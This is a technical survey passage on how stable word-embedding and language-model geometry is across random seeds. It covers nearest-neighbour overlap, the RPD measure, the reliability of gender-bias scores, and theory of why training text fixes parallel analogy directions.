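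### Nearest neighbours often change between runs

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured what share of a word's ten nearest neighbours two training runs have in common. They trained word2vec three times on New York Times arts articles and compared the three lists of neighbours for "international", which occurs 106 times in that corpus. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists. The three pairs of lists shared three, four and five words, an average overlap of 40%.

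They also trained word2vec ten times on the Penn Treebank, a small newspaper corpus. Overlap was mostly low for rare words and mostly high for very common words, but it could take almost any value for words of medium frequency. Even words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable.

Wendlandt and colleagues fitted a regression to explain the overlap scores of 2,521 words that occurred in all seven of their corpora. They used word2vec, GloVe and PPMI, which compresses a table of co-occurrence statistics and has no random component. They tried five vector sizes and trained each version of word2vec and GloVe five times, which gave nearly 28 million comparisons. The regression explained 30% of the variance in the scores ($R^2 = 0.301$).

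Part of speech was one of the largest factors. Average overlap was 47% for numerals, 25% to 31% for most other categories, and 22% for punctuation marks. Overlap was higher when the two sets of vectors came from the same corpus or the same algorithm, and GloVe was more stable than word2vec. Overlap was lower for words that first appeared late in the training data. This factor had the largest weights in the regression, but removing it only reduced $R^2$ to 0.291. Removing word frequency did not reduce $R^2$.

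Many of these comparisons paired vectors from different corpora, algorithms or vector sizes. The regression therefore explains why sets of word vectors differ in general, and its percentages don't estimate the overlap between two seeds.

Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the seed. They trained each method five times on four corpora of 41 to 49 million words, far larger than the arts articles. Even after 30 passes through the text, words in word2vec and GloVe kept fewer than 60% of their neighbours from one seed to another. The figure was around 90% for fastText, a relative of word2vec that builds a word's vector from vectors for short sequences of letters. More passes made word2vec much more stable, but GloVe became less stable after the fifth pass. Larger vectors made all three methods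 more stable, up to about 300 dimensions. Stability varied widely among words in every frequency band, not just those of medium frequency.

Low overlap also occurs in languages other than English. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2020) compared 26 languages using Wikipedia and the Bible. Most languages had many words with very low overlap and few with very high overlap. On Wikipedia, changing word2vec's seed caused about as much variation as training on a different sample of sentences.

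A regression on 37 languages linked heavy use of prefixes and suffixes to lower stability, and the absence of grammatical gender to higher stability. Burdick and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has more variants to place consistently in languages with more word forms. The regression's $R^2$ of 0.96 is not impressive, because it used 97 grammatical properties for only 37 languages. Its average error in predicting a language left out of the fit was 0.62, compared with 0.86 for guessing the mean. The difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.060$).

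### The overall table of similarities barely changes

On this evidence, two runs of word2vec seem to disagree about a large part of what they have learned. Zhou, Zheng and Huang (2020), in *RPD*, reached the opposite conclusion with a measure that uses every pair of words. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the two tables of word vectors, each scaled by its standard deviation. The relative pairwise inner product distance is

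$$\mathrm{RPD}(E_1,E_2) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lVert E_1E_1^{\mathsf T} - E_2E_2^{\mathsf T}\rVert^2}{\lVert E_1E_1^{\mathsf T}\rVert\,\lVert E_2E_2^{\mathsf T}\rVert}.$$

The matrix $EE^{\mathsf T}$ holds the dot product of every word vector with every other, so rotating an embedding doesn't change RPD. RPD is 0 when the two embeddings' $EE^{\mathsf T}$ matrices are identical. Zhou and colleagues simulated unrelated random vectors and got an RPD of about 0.953.

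| Comparison | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, different random start | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| Different corpora | 0.119 to 0.175 | 0.686 to 0.758 |

The corpora were Wikipedia text, news and TED talk transcripts. Switching algorithms also changed the vectors far more than switching random starts did. Word2vec and GloVe vectors trained on the same text were between 0.719 and 0.792 apart. Zhou and colleagues concluded that different random starts produce essentially the same vectors.

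RPD squares the differences, which exaggerates the contrast. A value of 0.119 is more than four times 0.027, but the typical difference between dot products is only about twice as large. RPD is also closely related to CKA. When the two matrices have the same overall size, expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{RPD} = 1 - \frac{\langle E_1E_1^{\mathsf T},\,E_2E_2^{\mathsf T}\rangle}{\lVert E_1E_1^{\mathsf T}\rVert\,\lVert E_2E_2^{\mathsf T}\rVert},$$

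and the fraction is linear CKA without the step of subtracting the mean. The scores of 0.027 and 0.059 therefore correspond to similarities of 0.973 and 0.941. Like CKA, RPD gives little weight to directions with low variance. And because it keeps the mean, any component that all the word vectors share counts as agreement.

### Near-ties explain the difference

Both results can be true of the same pair of runs. Rettenmeier trained word2vec twice on English Wikipedia and listed the words closest to "momentum". These are some of them:

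| Word | Cosine, run 1 | Rank, run 1 | Cosine, run 2 | Rank, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inertia | 0.639 | 1 | 0.639 | 1 |
| vorticity | 0.578 | 7 | 0.593 | 4 |
| gravitational | 0.577 | 8 | 0.587 | 7 |
| angular | 0.576 | 9 | 0.570 | 11 |
| relativistic | 0.572 | 10 | 0.564 | 16 |
| spin | 0.569 | 12 | 0.546 | 29 |
| velocity | 0.564 | 15 | 0.582 | 8 |

In run 1, the scores of the words ranked 7th to 15th are within 0.014 of one another. "Relativistic" lost 0.008 and fell six places, out of the top ten, while "velocity" gained 0.018 and rose seven places into it. Neighbour overlap is 80%.

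The cosines themselves changed by an average of only 0.009 across the top fifteen words from run 1, whose cosines were around 0.6. Applying the RPD formula to just these fifteen pairs gives about 0.0002. The figure for a whole vocabulary is larger, because most pairs of words have much smaller cosines, so the same change is a bigger share of them. In either case, a word that slips from 10th to 11th place counts as a complete loss in the overlap score but affects RPD only by how much its cosine changed.

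Rettenmeier tested this explanation on a large scale. Over repeated runs, the cosine between two words roughly follows a bell curve, with a mean and spread specific to that pair. These curves can be used to calculate the probability $p_s$ that word $s$ is the nearest neighbour of a given target. The probability that two runs agree on the nearest neighbour is $\sum_s p_s^2$. For "momentum", the nearest neighbour is "inertia" with probability 0.867 and "momenta" with probability 0.124, so two runs should agree about 77% of the time.

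Rettenmeier then repeated the calculation with every pair's spread replaced by the same constant, which removes information about which words move more than others. The predictions still correlated with the measured agreement at 0.968 to 0.995 across all seven languages and three methods. Whether a word keeps its nearest neighbour therefore depends almost entirely on how closely the candidate neighbours are bunched, and how much the word moves relative to other words matters little.

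Two words of equal frequency can have very differently crowded neighbourhoods, which may explain Wendlandt and colleagues' results for medium-frequency words. When Rettenmeier measured the change in a word's cosines directly, it varied by less than 20% over the whole frequency range for word2vec and showed no significant trend for the other two methods. Rettenmeier concludes that neighbour overlap is practically independent of the distance between runs. This is convincing for comparisons between words but goes too far for comparisons between methods, because neighbours would change more often if every cosine became noisier.

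The same experiments give an idea of how much each source of chance matters. Rettenmeier trained with the documents in a fixed order, in a shuffled order, and on random resamples in which some documents were missing and others repeated. Converted into the typical (root-mean-square) change in cosine between two runs, the results for English are:

| Documents | word2vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
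| Fixed order | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| Shuffled | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Resampled | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.048 |

Shuffling the documents doubled the variation in word2vec, so a study that changes only the starting vectors will underestimate how much runs can differ. Word2vec was more stable than GloVe when the documents stayed in the same order, but less stable when they were shuffled. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that word2vec was more stable than GloVe, because they varied only the starting vectors.

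FastText embeddings moved the most when retrained on the same text, even though Borah and colleagues found that they kept the most neighbours. This may be because words with similar spellings share many letter sequences, so a word's closest neighbours may be well separated from the rest. Differences in the training set-up could also have contributed.

### Analogy scores

Stable cosines are encouraging for concept directions but do not test them. Analogy questions are the standard test of whether related word pairs are separated by parallel steps. For example, one question tests whether the nearest word to king − man + woman, excluding those three words, is "queen". Rettenmeier ran such tests on 128 sets of vectors for each language and method, with the documents shuffled each time. On English, word2vec answered 71.9% of the questions correctly on average and GloVe 68.4%, with standard deviations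 between runs of only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

Scores varied more on smaller corpora. FastText's results on Finnish ranged from 38.6% to 47.4%, although part of that range may be due to the small size of the Finnish test, which has only about 1,000 questions. Rettenmeier recommends averaging at least five runs before claiming one method is better than another.

Two runs can have the same score but get different questions right. Two runs that each get 72% right could disagree on as many as 56% of the questions if they never missed the same one. The test also accepts steps that are far from parallel. In model A of the four-word example, king − man + woman is (4, 4), and the nearest of the four words is "queen" at (5, 4), even though the parallelism of the two gender steps is only 0.89. In a real vocabulary, the answer depends on which other words are nearby, so a small change in the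 steps can make an analogy fail when two words are nearly tied.

### The gender direction across 32 seeds

The most relevant experiment on a single concept comes from research on gender bias. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained word2vec and GloVe with 32 seeds each on three corpora, two from Reddit forums and one of Wikipedia articles. They used 23 pairs of gendered words, such as father and mother, to score how far other words leaned towards male or female.

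One of their three scoring rules, called RIPA, projects a word onto the gender direction defined by a pair. With $w$ as the word's vector and $m$ and $f$ as the vectors of the male and female words,

$$\mathrm{RIPA}_w = w\cdot\frac{m-f}{\lVert m-f\rVert}.$$

Like a cosine, this score does not depend on the orientation of the space. The scores of all the words together also determine the direction. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gender directions in two runs, written as columns. If the second run is an exact rotation of the first, $E_2 = E_1Q$, and every word has the same score in both, then $E_1g_1 = E_1Qg_2$. If the word vectors span the space, it follows that $g_1 = Qg_2$, so the two gender directions are the same up to the rotation.

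Real scores do not match exactly, so Du and colleagues measured their consistency with the intraclass correlation. For one gender pair, they arranged the scores in a table with $n$ rows, one for each scored word, and $k = 32$ columns, one for each seed. The measure is

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)},$$

where $MS_R$ is the variation between words, $MS_C$ is the variation between seeds and $MS_E$ is what remains after accounting for both. It is close to 1 when every seed gives each word nearly the same score, and close to 0 when the differences between words are no larger than the noise. They made a similar table for each scored word, with the 23 gender pairs as rows.

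Most words and most gender pairs had an ICC above 0.6 under all three scoring rules. By the usual convention, an ICC of 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate and 0.75 to 0.9 is good. Few words had an ICC below 0.5, but the share was higher among rare words. For word2vec on the Wikipedia corpus, 0.1% of the full vocabulary fell below 0.5, compared with 0.01% of a list of 10,000 common words. Singular pairs such as boy and girl gave more consistent scores than plural ones such as boys and girls.

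Du and colleagues also rotated the embeddings from different runs into alignment and measured how closely each word's vectors agreed. In a regression, this agreement was the best single predictor of how consistent a word's bias scores were. The choice of algorithm explained 18% of the variation in consistency, and the choice of corpus about 1%.

Bias scores can be much less stable in smaller experiments. Borah and colleagues trained three sets of vectors per method on about 46 million words of Wikipedia and ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). One version of it measures whether words for mathematics lie closer to male names, relative to female names, than words for the arts do. A score of 0 means no difference. These are the lowest and highest scores from the three runs:

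| Test, with male and female names | fastText | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or arts | 0.84 to 0.86 | 1.10 to 1.16 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| Science or arts | 1.08 to 1.09 | 1.22 to 1.28 | 0.29 to 0.42 |

Every run gave the same sign, but one word2vec run produced about twice the mathematics bias of another. Someone who trained only one model could easily misjudge the size of the effect. Borah and colleagues used a much smaller corpus than Du and colleagues and a different version of word2vec, one that predicts a word from its surroundings. Either difference could explain why their results varied more.

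When bias scores differ between seeds, the measure may be noisy or the models may have learned different amounts of bias. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers measure bias, distinguishes these explanations and notes that studies have yet to separate them. In either case, the gender direction may be the same across runs. A run could place gender at the same angles to most other concepts and still put mathematics slightly closer to the male side.

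### Parallelism itself

None of these studies measured how parallel the gender steps were in each run and compared the results across runs, and none rotated the gender direction from one run into another to see how closely the two agreed. Du and colleagues came nearest when they tested whether the 23 gender pairs give words similar scores, as they would if the pairs' directions were parallel. Most of the results passed the usual threshold, a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7, but with 23 pairs, an average correlation of only about 0.09 between the pairs' scores is enough to reach it. They also averaged the scores over the 32 seeds before testing, so the result does not show whether the pairs agree equally well in every run.

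The size of the jitter in cosines does allow a rough estimate. If all four vectors have length 1, the parallelism of the two gender steps is

$$\alpha = \frac{\cos(w,q) - \cos(w,k) - \cos(m,q) + \cos(m,k)}{2\sqrt{\big(1-\cos(w,m)\big)\big(1-\cos(q,k)\big)}},$$

where $w$, $m$, $q$ and $k$ stand for woman, man, queen and king. Over 32 runs, Rettenmeier found that the cosines between "momentum" and its nearest neighbours had standard deviations of about 0.01. If the four cosines in the numerator vary by that much and independently of one another, the numerator varies by about 0.02. Suppose that man and woman have a cosine of 0.7, and king and queen do too. The denominator is then 0.6, and $\alpha$ would vary by roughly 0.03 from run to run. With twice the jitter, it would vary by about 0.07.

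A parallelism of 0.6 should therefore stay roughly the same across word2vec runs on a corpus as large as Wikipedia, even as the lists of nearest neighbours change. This estimate is less certain for small corpora, where cosines may vary more, and for pairs of words that are very close together, because a small denominator magnifies the noise. Checking it would take little computing power, since Burdick and colleagues trained one set of word2vec vectors on 100,000 sentences in 13 seconds.

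## Why the training text might fix the geometry

Retraining word2vec on the same Wikipedia text changes a typical cosine by only 0.01 to 0.03. This may be because the text determines the geometry. Training adjusts the vectors to fit the statistics of the corpus, which are the same for every seed. If only one arrangement of vectors fits them best, every run should arrive at it, up to a rotation. This argument is close to a proof for simplified word embeddings, but it has gaps for language models, some of which matter a great deal for concept directions.

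### A loss that depends only on dot products

With word2vec's input vectors as the rows of a table $W$ and its output vectors as the rows of $W'$, the dot products that determine the loss are the entries of $WW'^{\mathsf T}$. If that table could take any values, the skip-gram loss would be lowest when each entry equalled the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words, give or take adjustments for the training options:

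$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

Here $P(i)$ is the frequency of word $i$, and $P(i,j)$ is the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. PMI is zero for two words that occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. It is computed by counting, so the random seed doesn't affect it.

But word vectors have only a few hundred coordinates, and a vocabulary has many thousands of words, so the dot products cannot match every entry of the PMI table. The text fixes the geometry only if it also fixes which approximation training finds. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this problem for a close relative of word2vec. They gave each word a single vector for both roles, replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products,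 and weighted the word pairs so that errors on all of them count equally. The loss then becomes

$$\mathcal L(W) = \frac g4\,\lVert WW^{\mathsf T} - M^\star\rVert_F^2 + \text{const}, \qquad M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P(i,j)-P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac12\big(P(i,j)+P(i)P(j)\big)},$$

where $g$ is a constant. Two words that occur together three times as often as chance would predict have $M^\star_{ij} = (3-1)/2 = 1$. Two words that never occur together have $M^\star_{ij} = -2$, whereas their PMI is minus infinity.

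The best $W$ with $d$ coordinates consists of the $d$ leading eigenvectors of $M^\star$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. As long as the $d$-th eigenvalue is positive and larger than the next one, the only other solutions are rotations of this one. The text then fixes every distance, angle and parallelism score.

To test the approximation, Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec answered 68.0% of a standard set of analogy questions correctly, and the simplified version answered 65.1%. Computing the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ directly, with no random seed and no training, gave 66.3%, almost as high as word2vec. The same calculation on the PMI table scored only 8.4%, because the huge negative values of rare pairs dominate the fit.

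The solution also describes the course of training. From a very small random start, the vectors acquire one eigenvector at a time. The variance along the $k$-th grows in an S-shaped curve from its starting value $s_k^2(0)$ to the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, in a time of about

$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2(0)}.$$

The eigenvalues come from the text, and the initialization appears only inside the logarithm, so different seeds should learn the same components in nearly the same order. On Wikipedia, the first three components corresponded to personal names, government and geography. The derivation for random initialization leaves out terms that become small, and Karkada and colleagues only conjecture that a rigorous proof is possible.

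The equal weighting matters because with unequal weights, as in ordinary word2vec, no general formula gives the best vectors. The loss still depends only on dot products, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't change it. But two runs could in principle settle on different tables of dot products, in which case their vectors would differ by more than a rotation.

### Separate word and context vectors

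The separate input and output vectors of ordinary word2vec create more freedom. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W$ with $WA$ and $W'$ with $W'(A^{-1})^{\mathsf T}$ leaves the dot products unchanged:

$$WA\,\big(W'(A^{-1})^{\mathsf T}\big)^{\mathsf T} = WAA^{-1}W'^{\mathsf T} = WW'^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix $A$ can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the loss alone no longer fixes the angles between input vectors.

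Gradient descent can remove this freedom. Let $G$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the table $WW'^{\mathsf T}$. With very small steps, $W$ changes at the rate $-GW'$ and $W'$ at the rate $-G^{\mathsf T}W$. It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(W^{\mathsf T}W\big) = -\big(W^{\mathsf T}GW' + W'^{\mathsf T}G^{\mathsf T}W\big) = \frac{d}{dt}\big(W'^{\mathsf T}W'\big).$$

The difference between $W^{\mathsf T}W$ and $W'^{\mathsf T}W'$ therefore stays constant throughout training. If both sets of vectors start close to zero, the two matrices remain nearly equal, and only a rotation $A$ keeps them equal. If the vectors start large and random, the difference is large and varies from seed to seed. Weight decay shrinks the difference over time. Whether two runs agree up to a rotation or only up to a linear map can thus depend on the size of the starting vectors and on weight decay, which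 have nothing to do with the text.

### Which word counts produce parallel steps

A text could fix the geometry completely and still put the step from king to queen at right angles to the step from man to woman. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, ask what word counts must look like for the steps to be parallel. In their model a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as male or female, royal or common. Each attribute influences the word's surroundings independently of the others:

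$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)} = \prod_{k} P^{(k)}\big(a_i^{(k)},\,a_j^{(k)}\big),$$

where $a_i^{(k)}$ is the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$, and the factor $P^{(k)}$ measures how readily words with those two values occur together.

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. King and queen differ only in gender, so when one subtracts their PMI with some third word $j$, every term except the one for gender cancels. The same thing happens with man and woman, which leaves the same term:

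$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},j) - \mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},j) = \mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},j) - \mathrm{PMI}(\text{woman},j).$$

For example, if "she" is eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", it must also be eight times as common near "woman" as near "man". If the dot products reproduce the PMI table, the step from "king" to "queen" has the same dot product with every word vector as the step from "man" to "woman". Since the word vectors span the space, the two steps must be identical.

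Fitting the ratio $P(i,j)/P(i)P(j)$ works less well than fitting its logarithm. The table of ratios has additional eigenvectors for combinations of attributes, such as being both male and royal, and including them makes the gender step differ between royalty and commoners. On Wikipedia counts, vectors fitted to the logarithm solved more analogies than vectors fitted to the ratio, which seems to conflict with the 8.4% that Karkada and colleagues found for PMI. The results probably differ because Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, so pairs that never occur together get about −4.6 instead of minus infinity.

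Parallel steps in this model don't depend on a few counts. Analogies remained highly accurate when Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the words and added random noise to the remaining counts. Accuracy also barely fell when they set to zero every co-occurrence in the Wikipedia table between words that form a pair, such as king and queen. The gender step evidently depends on how the two words relate to thousands of others, which is a reason to expect it to survive small changes in the data as well as a change of seed.

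Real words are more complicated than lists of independent attributes. "Bank" has several meanings, and some attributes apply only to certain kinds of word. Other theories derive similar conditions in different ways. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) proves that an exact linear analogy requires, among other conditions, that a shifted version of PMI be the same for every word pair in the analogy. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the whole word-context table, which vectors with a few hundred coordinates cannot do.

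Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, checked how well real text meets such a condition. They trained vectors to place words that occur together closer than words that don't. Let $\#(a,w)$ be the number of times $a$ occurs near $w$, and $\#(a)$ the number of times it occurs at all. If there is a constant $\zeta$ such that

$$\frac{\#(a,w)}{\#(a)} - \frac{\#(b,w)}{\#(b)} = \zeta\left(\frac{\#(c,w)}{\#(c)} - \frac{\#(d,w)}{\#(d)}\right) \quad\text{for every word } w,$$

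then the step from $a$ to $b$ is parallel to the step from $c$ to $d$. (Each vector also has its own scaling factor, and the result is exact when the four factors are equal.) The steps have equal lengths only if $\zeta = 1$, so parallel lines are more common than the parallelogram that analogy questions test for.

Ri and colleagues tested how nearly the condition holds by listing the differences on each side for all words $w$ and computing the cosine between the two lists. The cosine was 0.990 for prevent–preventing and follow–following, but only 0.0004 for guitar–string and church–altar, so whether a concept has parallel steps depends heavily on the concept. Across a large set of analogies, the average score for how well the steps in trained vectors line up was 0.433 for skip-gram and 0.423 for GloVe, where 1 is perfect alignment.

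Karkada and colleagues' solution helps explain these middling values. They took sets of about 30 word pairs, such as verbs in two forms, and compared the steps from one word to the other in each pair. In each set, they found one strong shared direction plus a spread of smaller variations that looked random. Adding coordinates at first captured more of the shared direction, but later mostly added variation. Although the variations look random, they come from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$, which are the same for every seed. Imperfect parallelism should therefore be about as reproducible as perfect parallelism, if the number of coordinates stays the same.

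### The law of final parallelism

Word embeddings have no hidden layers. Yang and colleagues derived a formula for parallelism in a small network that has one. The network multiplies the input by one weight matrix to get a hidden vector and by a second matrix to get the output, with no nonlinear function in between. Its data vary in shape and colour, which gives four classes. With $s = \pm1$ for square or circle and $c = \pm1$ for red or blue, the average hidden vector of any class has the form

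$$\mu = m + s\,f_S + c\,f_C + sc\,f_{SC}.$$

The vector $f_{SC}$ is the interaction, the part of the representation that depends on the combination of shape and colour. The shape direction is $2(f_S + f_{SC})$ among red objects and $2(f_S - f_{SC})$ among blue ones. If $f_S$ and $f_{SC}$ are perpendicular, the cosine between those two directions is

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert f_S\rVert^2 - \lVert f_{SC}\rVert^2}{\lVert f_S\rVert^2 + \lVert f_{SC}\rVert^2} = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert f_{SC}\rVert^2}{\lVert f_S\rVert^2}.$$

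Yang and colleagues call $f_S$ the signal and $f_{SC}$ the noise, so $\nu$ is a noise-to-signal ratio. This "noise" is a fixed property of the data and does not change with the seed. The inputs have a ratio $\nu_x$ of their own, and so do the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce ($\nu_y$). At the end of training, the parallelism in the hidden layer is

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-s}{1+s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\nu_x\,\nu_y},$$

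where $s$ now stands for the combined ratio instead of the shape.

If the inputs have a ratio of 0.25 and the targets a ratio of 0.04, then $s = \sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, and the final parallelism is $0.9/1.1 \approx 0.82$. This is between the parallelism of the inputs (0.60) and that of the targets (0.92). If either ratio is zero, the final parallelism is exactly 1.

The starting weights drop out because the signal and the interaction both keep growing. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of one of them in the hidden layer, and $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ its strengths in the inputs and targets. It grows at the rate

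$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda\,\lambda_x\lambda_y}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is larger the weaker the penalty on the output weights. While $\lambda$ is small, growth is roughly exponential and the starting value matters. Once $\lambda$ is large, $\lambda^2$ is approximately $4\lambda_x\lambda_y t/\gamma$, and the starting value becomes negligible. The ratio of interaction to signal then approaches $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$. The only exception is a strength of exactly zero, which never grows, so the law requires a non-zero start.

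The starting weights do affect the path to the end point. In the example, the signal at first grows at 100 times the relative rate of the interaction. Parallelism rises above 0.82 and falls back only when the interaction catches up. Yang and colleagues prove that the peak is higher for smaller starting weights and approaches 1 as they shrink towards zero, provided that $\nu_x\nu_y$ is below 1 and the initial parallelism is below its final value. The time spent near the peak also grows in proportion to the logarithm of how small the starting weights are. Real training stops after a finite time, so two runs with different starting scales could stop at different levels of parallelism even though both would converge to the same value if training continued.

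Changing the seed normally redraws the starting weights but keeps their scale. In a hidden layer of 512 units with Gaussian starting weights, redrawing them changes the initial strength of the signal or the interaction by about 6%. Two runs that differ only in seed should therefore follow nearly the same curve.

The law depends on strong assumptions:

- The output weights are always at their best values for the current hidden layer, as if they learned much faster than the rest of the network.
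- The four classes are equally large, and the average, shape, colour and interaction components are perpendicular to one another. Swapping the labels "square" and "circle", or "red" and "blue", leaves the pattern of dot products unchanged. Random starting weights meet this condition only approximately.
- Training minimises squared error on the whole dataset, in infinitely small steps.

Some of these can change without making the final parallelism depend on the seed. In a deeper linear network whose layers grow in step, the last hidden layer comes closer to the targets. With six hidden layers, the parallelism in the example is 0.90 instead of 0.82. With ReLU, a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero, the inputs matter more and the targets less. Noise-free targets then guarantee perfect parallelism only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1, at least in the symmetric case that Yang and colleagues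 could solve.

They also trained small ResNets to recognise shapes and colours, with 20 seeds per setting. As predicted, larger starting weights lowered the peak and more layers raised the final parallelism. These tests compared averages between settings and did not examine how closely individual seeds agreed. The law also does not give a number for a language model. The target in next-token prediction is whichever word happens to come next, and Yang and colleagues note that its noise-to-signal ratio may be far from negligible.

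### Models with identical predictions

The last step of a language model does have the dot-product form. Let $f(x)$ be the final vector that the model computes for a text $x$, and $g(y)$ the output vector of token $y$. The probability that $y$ comes next is

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Suppose two models of the same width give identical probabilities for every text and token. Comparing each token with a reference token $y_0$ removes the denominator:

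$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

Take as many tokens as the vectors have coordinates, and put their differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ in the columns of a matrix $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. The log-ratios are equal, so $L^{\mathsf T}f(x) = L'^{\mathsf T}f'(x)$. If $L$ is invertible, then

$$f(x) = (L^{\mathsf T})^{-1}L'^{\mathsf T}f'(x).$$

A single linear map therefore relates the two models on every text. This argument requires the text vectors and the token differences to each span the whole space (a diversity condition). The condition is plausible for GPT-2 because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates.

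Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, removed the diversity condition and allowed the two models to have different widths. They split each model's vectors into a part that affects the predictions and a part that does not. The first part lies in a subspace $\mathcal M$ for text vectors and a subspace $\mathcal N$ for token differences. Two models have the same next-token distribution exactly when suitably matched invertible linear maps relate their first parts. The other parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

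From this, Marconato and colleagues derive a theorem about linear properties. Take a text $t$ such as "All roads lead to Rome" and a question $q$ such as "What is the written language?". A model represents the question linearly if appending it to any text has the effect of one fixed matrix $A_q$ and one fixed vector $a_q$:

$$P_\Gamma f(t\,q) = P_\Gamma\big(A_q f(t) + a_q\big) \quad\text{for every text } t.$$

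Here $P_\Gamma$ projects onto a subspace $\Gamma$ that matters for the possible answers. The theorem requires that $\Gamma$ lie within $\mathcal N$ and that the part of $f(t)$ used in the equation lie within $\mathcal M$. Under these conditions, if one model has the property, so does every other model with the same next-token distribution. The same applies to certain linear probes, such as one that predicts from $f(t)$ alone how likely the model would be to answer "yes" if asked whether the text is in English.

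Exact parallelism between output vectors follows a similar rule. Within $\mathcal N$, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when, for some non-zero constant $\beta$,

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy}\mid x)}{p(\text{easiest}\mid x)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky}\mid x)}{p(\text{luckiest}\mid x)} \quad\text{for every text } x.$$

This equation involves only probabilities, so it holds in all models with the same predictions or in none. Outside $\mathcal N$, the steps need not be parallel in either model. If the diversity condition holds, $\mathcal N$ is the whole space, so this exception does not arise.

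Two training runs would produce identical predictions if both reached the best possible fit and both could represent the true distribution of text. Marconato and colleagues give reasons to doubt the second requirement. The width of the model limits which distributions it can represent, and the formula for $p(y\mid x)$ gives every sequence a nonzero probability, whereas some sequences never occur in real text. The theorem also assumes a shared vocabulary. It covers only the final vectors, but researchers often look for concept directions in the middle layers, for which no comparable theorem exists.

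### Models with similar predictions

In practice, separately trained models make somewhat different predictions. One might expect models with nearly identical predictions to have nearly the same geometry, but Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this need not be true. They measure the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

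$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

which is zero only when the two distributions match.

Their proof constructs pairs of models. In the first model, each group of inputs lies close to the output vector of its correct label. The second model has the same output vectors but assigns them to different labels, and moves each group of inputs along with its label. Both models choose the same labels, but different groups are now neighbours, so no linear map relates the two arrangements. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident. Their predictions converge, while the input vectors stay where they are:

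| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The mean canonical correlation would be 1 if a linear map related the two models.

Two models can be close in KL divergence but differ in geometry because the geometry depends on log-probabilities, including those of very unlikely tokens, which barely affect KL divergence. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but the effect on the KL divergence is less than 0.00001. In many contexts only a few tokens are plausible, so similar losses are weak evidence of similar geometry.

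Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement when they trained image classifiers twice on CIFAR-10. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. Test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is a weaker demonstration than the constructed pairs because the two runs' predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The networks also had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, which forces arbitrary choices about which classes are neighbours, whereas a language model with hundreds of dimensions has much more room.

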